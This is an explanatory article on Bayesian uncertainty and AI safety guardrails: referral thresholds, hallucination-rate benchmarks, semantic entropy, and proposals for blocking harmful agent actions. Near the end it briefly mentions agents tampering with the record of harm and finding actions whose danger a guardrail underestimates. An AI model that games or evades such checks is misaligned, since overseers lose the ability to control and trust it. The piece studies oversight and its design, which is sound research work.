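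Where novelty matters, the rule for referring cases to a person needs a separate estimate of the chance that a case is novel. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident in its chosen label, assuming that one of its labels applies, and there is an 8% chance that none does. The total chance of error is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.126, so the case should go to a person.

Estimating that 8% is hard. One idea is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It recognized bottles and cans as other things, since they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Another is to train a network to make uncertain predictions on a broad set of outside images. This improved detection in most tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of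 the familiar images.

Modelling the distribution of familiar inputs is not enough to identify unfamiliar ones, because an input can be probable under that distribution and even more probable under another. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar.

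### Chatbots that guess

A chatbot can refer a question too, by admitting that it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do so with a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test launched in October 2026, lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

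Differences in hallucination rate matter to users, but they don't measure the width of a posterior. The rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and refusals combined. Suppose two chatbots are perfectly calibrated and 70% sure of their answer to each of 100 questions. One answers every question and gets 30 wrong, so its rate is 100%. The other declines every question, so its rate is zero. The two have the same knowledge and uncertainty, and differ only in how sure they must be before they answer.

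The best confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalties for errors and referrals. The test's main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so a calibrated model maximizes it by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If instead an error loses 10 points, a referral loses 1 and a right answer scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

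The choice of costs can change how large the gap between two models looks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a main score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score was higher, at 54, and that score and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. If a person handled every question the model didn't fully answer, the average cost per question would be about 2.3 for Fable 5.1 and 0.8 for Carbon. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but on the rest it gave wrong answers far more often than Carbon did.

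The probabilities that a language model gives to its next word don't reliably measure its uncertainty about the answer. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that these can be spread over many words even when the model would give the same answer every time, because there are many ways to phrase it, and concentrated on a few when the underlying fact is in doubt. One remedy is to compute the *semantic entropy* by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. If ten answers are all worded differently, but nine give the year 1912 and one gives 1913, the entropy is 3.3 bits over the wordings and 0.5 bits over the meanings.

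Even semantic entropy is zero for a model that gives the same wrong year every time. A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, which takes little compute, but Gillis and Trappenberg report that these statements are less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. They add that none of these measures estimates a posterior, so none has a guarantee that still holds when the model, prompt or subject changes.

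### Blocking a dangerous action

An AI agent that can move money or change software may do harm that a later referral can't undo. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action against many theories of how the world works and blocking it if any plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the one who is right is in the minority, so it is safer to listen to the most worried member.

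Suppose four theories remain, and the limit on the chance of harm is 10%.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 60% |
| D | 0.02 | 90% |

The ordinary predictive probability of harm is 7.8%, so a rule based on averaging allows the action. The stricter rule uses the highest chance of harm among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.05, theory C is plausible and D is not, so the highest chance of harm is 60% and the system blocks the action. With α = 0.1, C is also excluded, the highest chance falls to 2%, and the system allows the action.

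The guarantee depends on the choice of α. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that if the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, however much data arrives. If α is smaller than that product, then with the same probability the true theory always counts as plausible, so the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory is at least as large as the real one. This holds even when observations depend on each other or on the agent's earlier actions.

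Such a guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and we want 99% certainty, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. Almost any action might look dangerous under some theory with so little support.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain limit causes an explosion and ends the game, so the most attractive options are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, and the game lasts up to 25 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

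With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it seldom intervened and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the simpler guardrail that uses the averaged probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Each theory has a prior weight of about one in a thousand, so there is no guarantee for any α above that. The game also drew the true theory from the agent's own prior, which is the best case for averaging.

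Many agents still died under a guardrail that used the true probabilities and allowed a 10% chance of harm per action. Over 25 actions, a 10% risk per action gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep the total risk below 5%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.2%. The referral rule therefore needs a much lower threshold for an agent that takes many steps than for a classifier that makes one decision.

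The main assumption is that the true theory has some prior weight. If it has none, the plausible theories can all predict that a harmful action is safe, just as the straight-line model was confidently wrong about the curve. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also list unsolved practical problems. Nobody can yet compute the posterior over theories of a realistic world, search it quickly for the most worrying plausible theory, or turn a description of harm in ordinary language into a reliable probability. An agent might also learn to find actions whose danger an approximate calculation underestimates.

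A guardrail may be able to stop an agent from tampering with the record of harm. A theory that predicts real harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well until the first tampering, so both remain plausible up to that point if the plausibility threshold α is small enough. If the theory of real harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### Later proposals

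*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1, but whose prior also allows for a huge loss, −L, which never actually occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it does nothing new. In an unfamiliar situation the loss becomes plausible again, and if the expected value drops to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 100 and a reward of 1 otherwise, a 2% chance of the loss is enough to trigger this.

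This is the referral rule with a built-in overestimate of the loss. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, while calling on mentors less and less often. They also prove that sufficiently simple kinds of new event first happen while a mentor is in control. The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. As before, the prior must give the true environment some weight. The theory builds on AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and that no computer can run exactly.

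*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data separates facts from claims, so a false sentence on a website is recorded as the fact that someone wrote it. No training signal depends on what happens after the system gives an answer, which is meant to keep it from learning to steer events. A guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

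The paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions, mainly that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not favour them. It gives requirements for the system rather than a finished design. Its guarantee is relative to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, or whether there is enough data for the posterior to reflect a hazard. Those may be the most important cases for an agent in an unfamiliar situation.

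Current guardrails have trouble making reliable forecasts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests language-model agents that predict the consequences of an action before taking it. The predictions were unreliable for the risks that matter most to safety, and good short-term forecasts did not consistently stay good over longer horizons. A Bayesian guardrail would have the same problem, because each of its theories also has to predict an action's consequences.

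### In what sense a model is "aware"

In the straight-line example, forecasts widen where data is scarce because the term φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) grows there. This term follows from the positions of the measurements and the assumed noise and prior. People sometimes describe such a model as aware of its own ignorance, but computing the term requires no introspection and could be done with pencil and paper.

Epistemic uncertainty measures how much predictions differ across the parameter settings that remain plausible given the data. A system can use it to decide when to refer a case, request a label or block an action. But it covers only the possibilities that the model includes, so it can fall almost to zero as the model converges on a wrong answer.

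Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use "honest" in a similarly limited sense. They call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the model and the data, and not on the effects those answers might have. They accept that an honest predictor can be wrong if the prior is bad, the data is scarce or the model leaves out the truth. Likewise, a model can be "aware" of what it has not learned about its parameters without any sign that they are the wrong ones to learn.
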